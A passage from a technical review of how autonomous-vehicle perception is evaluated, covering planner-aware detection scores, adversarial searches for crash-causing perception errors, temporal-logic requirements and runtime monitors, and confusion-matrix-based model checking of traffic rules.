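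At night, MonoDIS's mAP was close to zero, yet its PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects. If so, a detector can get a better PKL because the roads are quiet. That may be fair when estimating average harm, but a quiet road doesn't make it easier to detect a pedestrian who does appear.

The figures are also medians over frames, which the team chose to limit the influence of outliers. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it discards the frames that matter for safety, because a detector could fail disastrously in one frame in a hundred without changing its median.

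The network behind PKL isn't given the car's route, so at a junction it cannot determine whether the car is about to turn left or right. PKL can also fall as false detections increase. When Guo and colleagues placed a ring of ghost cars 3 metres from the ego vehicle, PKL was 217 for 10 cars but 179 for 30. They suspect that the network tries to plan a path through moderate traffic but keeps the car still when there is too much.

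### Weighting errors by a driving cost

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, objected to tying a score to one neural planner because it is hard to tell whether the detector or the planner caused a worse score, and because most real vehicles use other kinds of planner. They replaced the planner with a cost function, a formula that gives higher values to less desirable driving. It adds terms for straying from the lane, steering or accelerating a lot, and coming close to other road users. They set the weights of these terms so that the paths human drivers took in nuScenes have low costs.

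The planning sensitivity of a road user is how quickly this cost changes when the road user's position changes slightly. It then weights an ordinary error measure:

weighted error = average over road users of f(sensitivity) × error,

where f is a function that grows with sensitivity.

In one of their simulated examples, another vehicle approaches head-on, and two predictions of its path are equally inaccurate. One veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The other veers away and has 0.21. The vehicle's true path has 0.57. With f equal to 1 plus any excess over the true path's sensitivity, the dangerous prediction counts 1.33 times and the harmless one once. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is right only as a share of the larger figure.)

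One planner-aware detection metric divides the nuScenes matching distance by 1 plus the planner's sensitivity to the object, so a detection of a car with a sensitivity of 1 must be within 1 metre of the car's true position instead of 2. This rule lowered the MEGVII detector's average precision for cars, so some of its position errors were on cars that matter to the plan.

The weights also have weaknesses. Sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny movement, but a missed or ghost object is a large change. The closeness term is bell-shaped and therefore flat at its peak, so an object reported exactly at the ego vehicle's position would have almost no sensitivity. As printed, the detection version also depends only on the nearest road user, so all others get a weight of zero.

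### A different plan or a worse one

PKL measures how much the plan changes, and a changed plan isn't always worse. In the example with two options, a detector that misses a pedestrian might change the prediction from a 90% chance of stopping to a 90% chance of driving on. That adds 1.76, the same as the ghost that caused a needless stop.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, use traffic cones to show that a larger change to the plan is not always more harmful. A falsely detected cone can cause a wide detour that harms nobody, while a cone reported slightly out of place can cause a small detour in which the car hits it. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, an error that makes it choose the other side changes the plan a lot but makes the outcome no worse.

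The TIP measure applies to planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility, which rises with progress and falls with collisions, discomfort and breaches of traffic rules. Suppose a car 2 metres wide can either drive on or brake hard. Driving on has a utility of −10 if a cone is within 1 metre of the car's centre line and 0 otherwise. Braking hard always has a utility of −5. The cone is actually 2 to 3 metres to the left, so driving on is better by 5 points. If perception reports it 0 to 1 metre to the left, braking looks better by 5 points, so the error has shifted the comparison by 10 points in the wrong direction. If perception instead reports the cone 2 metres to the right, the position error is larger, but the comparison doesn't change.

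Li and Yang call the part of an error that moves the comparison planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant. The TIP score is the largest shift against the truly best action, over all the alternatives that the planner considers:

TIP = min over actions a of [ξ_detected(a) − ξ_reference(a)],

where ξ(a) is the utility of the best action minus the utility of a. The score is 0 or negative, and more negative is worse.

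Ten drivers judged which perception error was worse in 258 pairs of recorded scenarios on which the scores disagreed. They agreed with TIP rather than NDS 82% of the time, and with TIP rather than PKL 61% of the time. TIP's lead over PKL is modest, and human judgement is a weak test of a score meant to improve on intuition.

TIP also falls when a perception error narrows the gap between two actions without changing which one the planner chooses. Li and Yang count this as an advantage because such an error brings the planner closer to a wrong decision. However, a low TIP score does not imply bad driving in that frame.

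Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, run a detector at low and at high resolution, pass each result to a planner or braking controller, and score both actions against the reference scene. The value of the high-resolution detection is the loss from the low-resolution action minus the loss from the high-resolution one. This value would never be negative if a better detector always led to better decisions.

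On all 850 labelled nuScenes scenes, using a higher-resolution detector changed the loss of a simple braking controller in 2,893 of 34,149 frames, and increased it in 47% of those. Across all the datasets and planners tested, this share ranged from 34% to 62%. In one frame, the higher-resolution detector found a bus that the lower-resolution one had missed, but placed it in the car's path when it was beside the car. The controller braked hard unnecessarily, which was worse than if the detector had missed the bus.

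Better detection can still help the controller, as on KITTI, where higher resolution cut the braking controller's loss by about half. But these results show that a detector can improve overall while introducing new errors in specific frames, which an average will hide.

### Whether the scores predict driving

All of these are offline scores, calculated from recorded data. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether such scores predict how well a car drives in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight lidar detectors and kept a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then ran each of the 16 versions with the same planner on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in the CARLA simulator. The table gives the correlation, ignoring its sign, between each offline score and two results: a driving score that combines progress with penalties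 for infractions, and the number of collisions.

| Offline score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Distance between end points of plans | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The two plan-based scores compare the planner's path on the reference objects with its path on the detected ones. PKL uses the same idea with a more complex comparison, but Schreier and colleagues did not test it. Their result casts some doubt on planner-based scoring, because ordinary detection scores predicted collisions better than the plan-based scores did, even though the plan-based scores used the same planner that drove the vehicle. One possible reason is that the plan-based scores average over every frame, and most frames contain no danger.

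Average precision weighted towards near objects correlated most strongly with collisions, at 0.955. It correlated less strongly with the driving score than unweighted average precision did, because it gives higher scores to overly cautious cars that finish less of the route.

The ranking of the scores is much less certain than the finding that they all correlate with driving performance. With 16 points, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.95, and two versions of one detector are not independent points. Including half-trained detectors also widens the range of quality, which makes high correlations easier to get. The offline scores were calculated from logs of the same drives, so the study did not test whether they predict performance on new roads.

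Some offline metrics for planners are also poor predictors of driving quality. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on a test with recorded data and in a simulator that responds to the car's actions. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the collision component of the offline score had a correlation of only 0.45 with simulated driving, compared with 0.83 for the progress component. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reported that the usual measure of how closely a system copies an expert's actions was only very weakly correlated with driving quality.

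Pham Cong and Ho checked their own measure in the same way. In 70 cases where higher resolution changed a published planner's safety result over eight seconds of simulated driving, the single-frame value had the right sign 57% of the time, with an interval of 41% to 73%. This is consistent with chance, so a planner-based score for one frame has not yet been shown to predict what happens next.

### High scores that end in a crash

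In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) at the British company Five AI searched for sequences of perception errors that cause a collision despite a high perception score. They tested two planners in five simulated scenarios. The search first hides one vehicle at a time from the planner for the whole scenario. If the autonomous car crashes, the program shortens the gap in detection until it is barely long enough to cause the crash. The program then restores detections at random, with small errors in position and heading, and keeps a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes.

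The next table gives the results of the search that used NDS. Each count is one vehicle in one frame.

| Scenario | Missed | Found | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 148 | 327 | 6 cm | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 | 615 | under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 22 | 706 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 27 | 600 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
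| Turning left across traffic | 1 | 389 | 6 cm | 0.98 |

In the left turn, a single miss and position errors of a few centimetres were enough. Most of the sequences the search found scored higher than 99% of scenes in a nuScenes sample on which the team ran BEVFusion, a real detector. The lane-following result is weaker because it involved missing a car in almost a third of frames, a rate that engineers would find concerning.

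Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned each planner until it survived 100 random samples of typical errors, drawn from a statistical model of BEVFusion's mistakes. Surviving 100 samples rules out only crash rates above about 3%. The model also rated the error sequences that caused crashes as fairly likely. But small random changes to a sequence usually prevented the crash, so each one occupies a small region among all possible errors. The team could not work out how often a real car would encounter such a sequence, because the data are insufficient to determine it.

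The study also includes only cars, gives the tracking software their true speeds, and has the other vehicles follow fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle does. These simplifications do not weaken the main conclusion that a high NDS does not guarantee that a planner can drive safely using the detections, because one example per planner is enough to show this. Some sequences worked by gradually misleading the tracking software, which suggests that even a planner-based score would miss them if it were computed separately for each frame.

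### Inserting objects that are not there

Philion and colleagues had placed ghosts at every point of a grid to map where PKL rises, and found the worst positions mostly along the car's likely path. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, published in November 2026, turned this kind of map into a method that runs while the car is driving. Their aim was to save computation by examining only part of each camera image at high resolution:

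1. A detector processes the whole image at low resolution, and the planner chooses an action.
2. The program adds a hypothetical object at one place after another and records where it would change the action. The team calls these places the decision-sensitivity field.
3. It also lists the detections on which the current action rests, called the support.
4. The detector examines only these regions at high resolution. If the action changes, the program repeats the steps until nothing new needs checking.

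Their braking controller keeps the car's speed if stopping 2 metres short of an object takes less than 1 m/s² of deceleration, slows down if it takes at least 1 m/s², and brakes hard if it takes at least 3.5 m/s². Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the hypothetical object is stationary. While the car keeps its speed, the field reaches 52 metres ahead in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. When the car is slowing down, only an object within about 16 metres would change the action. When it is already braking hard, the field is empty because no stronger action exists. The support is essential then, since the car might be braking for a ghost.

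The method provably gives the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution for two classes of planner. The first calculates the braking required for each object and applies the largest amount. The second chooses from fixed paths, judging each by its worst object. The proof also requires that the detector find the same objects in a cropped region as in the whole image, and that the regions cover every object. Real images satisfy these conditions only approximately. On three datasets, the action matched the one from the whole high-resolution image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

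The high-resolution action can itself be wrong, so matching it does not guarantee a correct action. On the three datasets, the method found 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking and that low resolution had missed. In simulated braking on 155 routes with three runs each, 0.4% of the method's runs (about two) ended in a preventable collision, compared with 1.1% (about five) for full high resolution. These counts are too small to show a difference.

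For validation, the field serves as a perception zone based on one planner's decisions. It shows where missing an object would change what the car does now, and it can be far smaller than a zone based on every possible collision.

### When the planner changes

If the planner is bad enough, every method in this section can miss every perception error. For example, a planner that ignores other road users produces the same plan from any object list, so every detector gets a perfect PKL of 0. The planner's decision-sensitivity field is also always empty, so there is no region that perception needs to check.

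A milder version appears in Li and Yang's own tests. They tested the effect of missing a stationary vehicle in the path of a car travelling at 14 m/s, using two planners. One brakes at up to 4 m/s² and stops in about 30 metres, and the other brakes at up to 6 m/s² and stops in about 20. With the gentler planner, TIP rated a miss at 30 metres as worse than one at 20, because at 20 metres the car would hit the vehicle even if it detected it. Li and Yang present this as insight that other scores lack. But with those stopping distances, detecting the vehicle at 20 metres would still cut the impact speed from 14 to about 9 m/s, so TIP understates how serious the miss is when the planner brakes weakly.

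Planners also differ in which errors they tolerate. Pham Cong and Ho found 79 frames in which higher resolution changed the loss of both systems they were comparing, and in 40 of them it helped one and harmed the other. On another dataset, higher resolution changed the safety loss of one published planner in 45 of 1,440 situations and of another in only 5. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes closed-loop tests in which two planners received the true positions of all objects in the cameras' view. One succeeded in 90% of the tests and the other in 57%, so better perception has much less room to help the second. An improvement that helped the first planner with all three detectors helped the second with only two.

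A component validated with one planner may therefore fail with another. Pham Cong and colleagues tested this by switching from a controller that assumes a straight path to one that follows a curve. On one dataset, the curved-path controller matched its high-resolution action in 94.6% of frames when it used the straight-path regions and in 97.5% when it used its own.

Li and Yang accept that planner-based scores are valid only for the planner that produced them, and that engineers should verify the planner first. This works for a company that builds both the perception system and the planner and tests every release, but it is a poor basis for a contract with a perception supplier. The supplier may never see the planner and cannot be held to a pass mark that changes whenever the carmaker updates the planner.

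A requirement can instead leave the planner out, as the reachability zone does. Kaul and colleagues also leave it out, scoring an error by the effort a car would need to avoid the collision, so developers can use the score before the rest of the software exists. This approach is stricter because it penalizes a detector even for errors that the planner would have handled safely.

Even these requirements depend partly on the planner, because the reachability zone assumes a reaction time and a braking rate. But both assumptions are explicit, so an engineer can see when a new planner breaks them. If the new planner takes a full second to react instead of half a second, the zone must reach 5 metres further at 10 m/s. With PKL, the engineer has to run the new planner on all the data again to learn whether the old result still holds. The reachability zone is therefore the better choice for the pass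 mark, with planner-based scores and searches like Sadeghi and colleagues' used to look for dangerous cases in each release.

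## Requirements on sequences of frames, written in logic

Shuffling the frames of a recording does not change its average precision, although no car could drive using the shuffled frames. A planner predicts where objects are heading from their recent positions, so it can go wrong because of errors that no single frame reveals, such as a label that flickers, an object that vanishes or one that jumps across the road. Tracking scores count swapped identities, but they add them up over a dataset and set no limit on the errors affecting any one pedestrian.

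All three errors appear in a six-frame example from KITTI in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022). The frames cover a fifth of a second at the paper's assumed frame rate. The example uses the output of SqueezeDet, a published detector, with the detected objects numbered by hand.

| Frame | Object 2 | Object 3, left edge in pixels | Object 4 |
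|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 522 | pedestrian |
| 1 | cyclist | 877 | missing |
| 2 | pedestrian | 911 | missing |
| 3 | cyclist | 541 | car |
| 4 | pedestrian | missing | missing |
| 5 | cyclist | 552 | missing |

Some of these errors come from the object numbering, not the detector. For instance, the pedestrian who is object 4 in frame 0 is object 3 in frame 1. A planner that uses the numbers to predict paths would go wrong in either case.

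### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences. It starts from statements that are true or false in a single frame, such as "the detector reports the pedestrian", and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". It then adds operators for time. If p and q are statements, then in frame i:

- "next p" is true if p is true in frame i + 1.
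- "always p" is true if p is true in frame i and in every later frame.
- "eventually p" is true if p is true in frame i or in at least one later frame.
- "p until q" is true if q is true in frame i or some later frame, and p is true in every frame from i up to that one.

Engineers can also attach time limits, as in "eventually within 0.3 seconds". Without a limit, a detector that reports a pedestrian after ten minutes would still satisfy the requirement.

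Writing a requirement in logic forces the writer to decide exactly what it means. For example, the pedestrian crossing requirement allows one missed frame in five. This could mean at most one miss in any five consecutive frames, which is written as "always, if the detector misses the pedestrian, it finds them in each of the next four frames". It could also mean a limit on the misses over a whole approach, which needs a different and very long formula because these operators cannot count misses.

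### Identities, classes and confidence

The number of objects changes from frame to frame, and plain temporal logic cannot refer to "the same object as before". Dokhanchi and colleagues added this ability in 2018 with Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL). A TQTL formula can state a requirement on every object in a frame or on at least one, use an object's identity number, class and confidence, and save the current frame to compare later frames with it.

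Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, quote a typical requirement. If the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it must still classify the same object as a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6, in the next five frames. With two frames instead of five, the formula is

The following formula requires that whenever the perception system classifies an object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it still detects the same object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in each of the next two frames:

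□ ∀a@x. [(C(a) = cyclist ∧ P(a) > 0.7) → □(1 ≤ F − x ≤ 2 → ∃b. (b = a ∧ C(b) = cyclist ∧ P(b) > 0.6))].

Here □ means "in the current frame and every later one", C and P give an object's class and confidence, x is the number of the frame in which a is detected, and F is the number of the frame being evaluated.

Here □ means "always", ∀ "for every", ∃ "there is", ∧ "and", and → "if ... then". C is the class and P the confidence. "∀a@x" goes through every object a in the current frame and saves that frame's number as x. F is the number of the frame the formula has reached, so F − x is the number of frames since frame x. b = a means the two objects have the same identity number.

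Here are five invented frames with two objects, and the value of the part in square brackets for the cyclist.

| Frame | Object 1 | Object 2 | Does the rule hold for object 1 from here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist, 0.75 | car, 0.90 | Yes. Frames 1 and 2 both have a cyclist above 0.6. |
| 1 | cyclist, 0.65 | car, 0.91 | Yes. The confidence is too low for the rule to apply. |
| 2 | cyclist, 0.72 | car, 0.91 | No. In frame 3 the label is "pedestrian". |
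| 3 | pedestrian, 0.70 | car, 0.92 | Yes. The rule applies only to cyclists. |
| 4 | cyclist, 0.80 | car, 0.92 | Yes. There are no later frames to check. |

The car never triggers the rule. The outer "always" requires the rule to hold for every object in every frame, so the formula is false because the rule fails in frame 2.

Small choices in the formula can change the result. If object 1 had vanished in frame 3, the rule would also have failed, because it requires an object b to exist. If the rule had instead required every later object with the same number to be a cyclist, a vanished cyclist would have passed. Frame 4 passes because the recording ends there, whatever would have happened next. If the threshold were 0.75 instead of 0.7, no frame before the last would trigger the rule, and the same five frames would pass.

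### Adding regions

TQTL cannot compare the places that objects occupy, so it cannot express the requirement that a car must not jump. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore combined it with a spatial logic to create Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which treats each box as a set of points. A formula can take the overlap or union of two regions, take everything outside a region, measure a region's area, or test whether it is empty. The time operators also apply to regions. "Always" gives the points that an object covers in every frame, and "eventually" gives those it covers in at least one.

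One STPL requirement is that, for three frames after a car first appears, its box must overlap its earlier position by at least 10% of the later box's area. The same test works for other objects. In the KITTI example, object 2's boxes in frames 0 and 1 overlap by 91% of the later box's area. Object 3's box ends at pixel 632 in frame 0 and starts at pixel 877 in frame 1, so the two boxes do not overlap and the test detects the jump.

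STPL can also express requirements in three dimensions, for example that every box around a car must contain at least one lidar point unless something hides the car.

### Violations in public data

On the six KITTI frames, three of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules on classes, confidence and persistence failed:

- Once an object has a class, it keeps that class until it disappears. Object 2 broke this rule when it changed from cyclist to pedestrian.
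- An object's confidence must not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the camera's frame rate drops. Object 2's confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one frame.
- A new object must still be there in the next two frames. Object 4 was not.

These checks need no reference data, because a sequence that contradicts itself must contain an error, even if nobody knows which frame is wrong. Engineers can therefore run them on as much unlabelled driving as they can record.

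The team also applied the method to the human labels, treating them as a detector's output. The rule was that if a confidently detected object disappears from the middle of the picture, another object must be hiding it. They used it to check the label "largely occluded" in the 21 sequences of KITTI's tracking benchmark and found inconsistencies in 17. In one sequence of 390 images, the program took less than two seconds to flag three frames where a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame.

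This is useful evidence that reference data also contain errors. The number of errors is less clear, because the paper gives no total for the 17 sequences and reports no independent review of the flagged labels.

The team applied a rule to nuScenes that a car driving towards the ego vehicle must also have been present in the previous frame. One oncoming car broke the rule because it had no label in one frame, where no laser pulse had hit it, but had one in the next. The nuScenes detection score would have ignored the car in the earlier frame unless radar had picked it up.

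### Which formulas a computer can check quickly

The time needed to check an arbitrary STPL formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a fragment of STPL, the "almost arbitrarily nested" formulas, that avoids this growth. In this fragment, once a formula saves a new frame, the subformula that follows cannot refer to times or objects saved earlier.

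The cyclist rule qualifies because it saves one frame at a time and compares later frames only with that one. A rule that an object leaving the picture on the right may come back only from the right does not qualify as written, because it saves an object in one frame, saves it again in the next, and compares the two.

For formulas in the fragment that do not use regions, the checking time is at most proportional to

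(objects per frame)^(nested object variables) × saved-frame variables × formula length × (number of frames)².

Checking a formula takes time polynomial in the number of frames, but the number of ways to assign objects to its variables can be large. With 24 objects in a frame, a formula with one object variable has 24 cases to try, and a formula with three has 13,824. Operations on regions add to the running time, which stays polynomial if the software stores regions on a grid of fixed resolution but can become exponential if it keeps them as growing lists of rectangles.

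The team timed their program on Berkeley DeepDrive, another public driving dataset. For 200 frames, it took 0.008 seconds to check that every object stayed within a given rectangle, and 47 seconds to check the rule about hidden objects. Checking that each object kept exactly the same box in all later frames took 16 seconds for 100 frames and 64 seconds for 200. If the time kept growing with the square of the number of frames, checking an hour recorded at 10 frames a second would take about 24 days, so engineers would have to cut long recordings into pieces.

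### Monitors that run while the car drives

The same formulas can run inside the car, except that a live monitor cannot look into the future. It has to look back instead, or give its verdict a few frames late. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor of this kind and connected it to the CARLA simulator, with a published detector and tracker. They used two rules:

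- An object with a confidence above 0.8 that is well inside the picture must also have been in the previous frame, with a confidence above 0.7.
- At least 30% of each object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame.

With ten objects in view, each rule took about half a millisecond per frame, which is fast enough for a car. The experiment measured only speed, not how many detection errors the rules would catch or how often they would raise a false alarm.

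The rule on confident objects is likely to raise false alarms. In one of the team's own test scenes, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crosses the road. If the detector detects such a person with high confidence as soon as they come into view, the detection violates the rule even though it is correct. A second sensor can help, because an object that both the camera and the lidar detect is probably real.

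### Working out which component is wrong

Antonante and colleagues' 2022 paper builds a theory on such comparisons. Its basic diagnostic test compares the objects found by a lidar detector and a camera detector, and fails if they differ. A failure shows only that at least one detector or the test itself is wrong, so the method combines several tests and looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results.

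Suppose a third component, sensor fusion, merges the two lists, and a second test compares the camera's list with the merged one. If both tests fail, a fault in the camera detector alone is the smallest explanation, because otherwise the lidar detector and the fusion would both have to be wrong. But fusion software can copy a mistake from its input. If the lidar detector misses a pedestrian and the merged list omits the pedestrian too, both tests fail, and this simple version of the method wrongly identifies the camera detector as faulty. The paper also has versions that learn from data how faults tend to occur together, which should help with cases like this.

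Any such method can identify only a limited number of faults. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), which presented the first version of the theory, adapted results from work on computers with many processors that check one another. To identify up to t faulty modules with certainty, a system needs at least 2t + 1 modules. With only 2t, the faulty half could agree with one another and be indistinguishable from the correct half. Comparing a car's two detectors can therefore reveal a disagreement but not which detector is wrong.

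Identifying up to t faulty modules also requires at least t others to test each module. Suppose five modules form a ring, each testing the next. If only module 1 is faulty, module 5 reports it, and the tests by modules 2, 3 and 4 pass. Module 1's verdict on module 2 is unreliable. If module 2 is also faulty and happens to pass module 3, the results can be exactly the same. This ring can therefore identify one fault but not two, even though five modules would be enough for two with more tests between them.

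These checks can detect a fault only if it produces an inconsistency. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that were trained on similar data and assign the same wrong label, so comparing their outputs reveals no fault.

One of their probabilistic models handles this case badly. It multiplies together the chances that the test overlooks each fault. If each chance is 10%, the model predicts that the test will pass only 1% of the time when both detectors are wrong. The model therefore treats a double fault as easier to notice than a single one, whereas two detectors with the same blind spot would pass the test nearly every time.

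Some of the paper's algorithms found faults more accurately than common baselines in a driving simulator running the open-source driving software Apollo. In realistic scenes they gave enough warning to stop the car before a crash, and they typically ran in under five milliseconds. The paper does not cover what the car should do after each alarm.

### Voting inside a safety zone

A live comparison can also use a perception zone. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compares only the objects inside a zone whose size depends on the vehicle's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Several different neural networks detect these objects, and a monitor compares the resulting classes, distances and box sizes. The monitor accepts an object only if a majority of the networks agree on it, and excludes any network that deviates by more than a set tolerance. A serious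 disagreement can trigger an emergency stop.

The team at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany tested the monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. They stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box in the ID.3's way. The camera network classified the box as a truck, the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop when the box entered the zone.

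The stop shows that the parts work together, but it did not result from a majority vote, because there were only two networks. The paper's abstract mentions "extensive vehicle testing", but the evaluation consists of two staged scenes, with no rates of missed faults or false alarms. The design also includes a simpler fallback detector without machine learning, but the team has not yet tested the switch to it.

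A second monitor in the same car checks for scenes unlike the training data. It stopped the car for a person lying on the road. After the team retrained the perception network on that recording, the monitor no longer raised an alarm for the same situation, but this is little evidence about other people in other positions.

Treating unfamiliar input as a sign of error is also risky, because a network can handle unusual images correctly and make mistakes on ordinary ones. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches.

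### Monitoring without an object list

Some newer systems never produce a list of objects. They turn each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which similar scenes tend to have similar values, and choose actions from that. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) keeps the time operators but replaces statements about objects with statements about the distance between embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the statement is true if the current image's embedding is close enough to the embedding of at least one of them.

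In one example, a robot should always be in the state "object not grasped". Over four steps, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02. "Always" is scored by the smallest margin, which is negative, so the requirement fails at the last step, when the robot has grasped the object. The margins also show when a violation is near, which a true-or-false result cannot.

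The verdicts depend on the threshold, which the team sets with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to limit how often verdicts on new ones are wrong. The guarantee applies only if the new examples come from the same source as the held-out ones, which is hard to ensure on public roads. The experiments covered robot navigation and manipulation, not road driving, so there is no evidence yet that "a pedestrian is about to step out" corresponds to a distance in such a space.

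Other driving models write out their reasoning before they act, which allows another consistency check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses language models to judge whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre in the written reasoning. In one case, the manoeuvre was a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved to the right, and the car did move left relative to its lane, so a monitor without the right frame of reference would wrongly report a contradiction. The strongest judge's F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.82 when it received positions relative to the lane instead of raw coordinates.

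### Consistently wrong

As with invariants, a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the rules against flickering, vanishing and jumping. A detector that had labelled the woman in Tempe a vehicle throughout would have satisfied the rule against changing labels. Worse, a detector breaks that rule if it first mistakes a distant cyclist for a pedestrian and then corrects itself, or if it correctly changes the label of someone who gets off a bicycle and walks. Training a detector to satisfy such formulas without a separate accuracy requirement could therefore make its labels more persistent instead of more accurate.

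Someone also has to write the formulas, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues admit are "rather complex even for experts". In their own paper, the overlap requirement is about cars, but the printed formula applies to every object. The paper reports that the six KITTI frames satisfy it. That is true if the formula covers only cars, but object 3's jump from one side of the picture to the other violates the printed version. An engineer who tested a product with the wrong version would be checking a different requirement from the one intended.

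Translating a safety goal into a formula is harder still. Ferreira and colleagues compare a factory robot with a car. To keep the robot from hitting people, a monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. A car could hardly drive if it stopped for everything its laser detected, so its monitor also needs information about what the objects are. That information comes from the same kind of neural network that the monitor is supposed to check.

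The thresholds are the weakest part of these requirements, because none of the figures above, from the 0.7 for cyclists to the 30% overlap, comes from a calculation of what a planner can tolerate. Confidence values are a particularly poor basis for a threshold, since neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. Aslam and colleagues say that they derive their tolerances from a hazard analysis, but they do not publish the values. It would be better to start from the planner, for example by finding how many frames in a row a pedestrian can go undetected before the planner brakes too late, and to write that number into the formula.

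Even with good thresholds, one bad frame in a million makes an "always" formula false, and no real detector will avoid that. Engineers therefore also need to know the probability that a requirement holds over a whole manoeuvre, which they can estimate from how often the detector confuses one class with another.

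## From a table of classification errors to the chance that a traffic rule is kept

Developers usually record a detector's classification errors in a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the detector reports each label for each true class. The matrix describes only the detector, so to calculate the chance that a car keeps a traffic rule, engineers also need to know how the car responds to each label.

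### Three looks at a crossing

Suppose a car's detector checks a crossing three times before the car must decide whether to stop. Each check independently finds a waiting pedestrian with probability 0.9 and falsely reports one at an empty crossing with probability 0.05. The chance that the car responds correctly depends on how many detections the controller, the software that sets speed and braking, needs before it stops the car.

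| Detections needed to stop | Stops for a pedestrian | Avoids a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.729 | 0.9999 |
| At least two | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| At least one | 0.999 | 0.857 |

Two cars use the same detector, but one drives past 27% of waiting pedestrians and the other drives past 0.1%. The second car also stops at one in seven empty crossings, and a driver behind may run into it.

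Higher recall isn't always better either. A second detector might have a recall of 0.95 per look and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. In the car that stops after any one detection, it produces about nine more correct stops per 10,000 pedestrians but lowers the chance of avoiding a needless stop from 0.857 to 0.614.

### Building the chain

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to do this calculation for any controller that works in discrete steps. In their example, the road is a row of 65 cells and the crossing is beside cell 57. The car's state is its cell and its speed, in cells per step, and the speed can change by at most one per step. A pedestrian, some other object or nothing is at the crossing, and this never changes. The car has three rules:

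- If a pedestrian is there, the car must stop in cell 56.
- If no pedestrian is there, it must not stop in cell 56.
- It must never stop in an earlier cell.

Each rule becomes a temporal-logic formula. The first is "always, if there is a pedestrian, the car is not in cell 56 or beyond, unless it is standing still in cell 56". The third formula as printed also forbids stopping in cell 56, which would make the first impossible to obey, but the paper's text gives the rule correctly.

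The confusion matrix in the example is invented.

| Reported label | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

At each step the detector reports one label, and the controller treats it as correct. If the label is "nothing", the car accelerates towards its maximum speed. If it is "other object", the car slows to one cell per step. If it is "pedestrian", the car follows a braking plan that provably obeys the rules as long as every label is right.

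The algorithm combines the matrix C and the controller K into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one:

1. Fix what is really at the crossing, x, and set all transition probabilities to zero.
2. For every state s of the car and every label y, look up the state s′ = K(s, y) to which the controller would take the car.
3. Add C(y, x), the chance of label y when the truth is x, to the probability of moving from s to s′.

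For example, suppose a pedestrian is waiting and the car is in cell 55, moving at its maximum speed of 1. If the label is "pedestrian", which has probability 10/15, the car moves to cell 56 at speed 0. With either of the other two labels, it moves to cell 56 at speed 1, so the algorithm adds their probabilities to get 5/15.

A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the model is to satisfy the formula. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that keep the rules, where the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Badithela and colleagues used an existing checker called Storm. Such tools have handled chains with billions of states, and the chain for this car has only 715.

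### Speed, precision and recall

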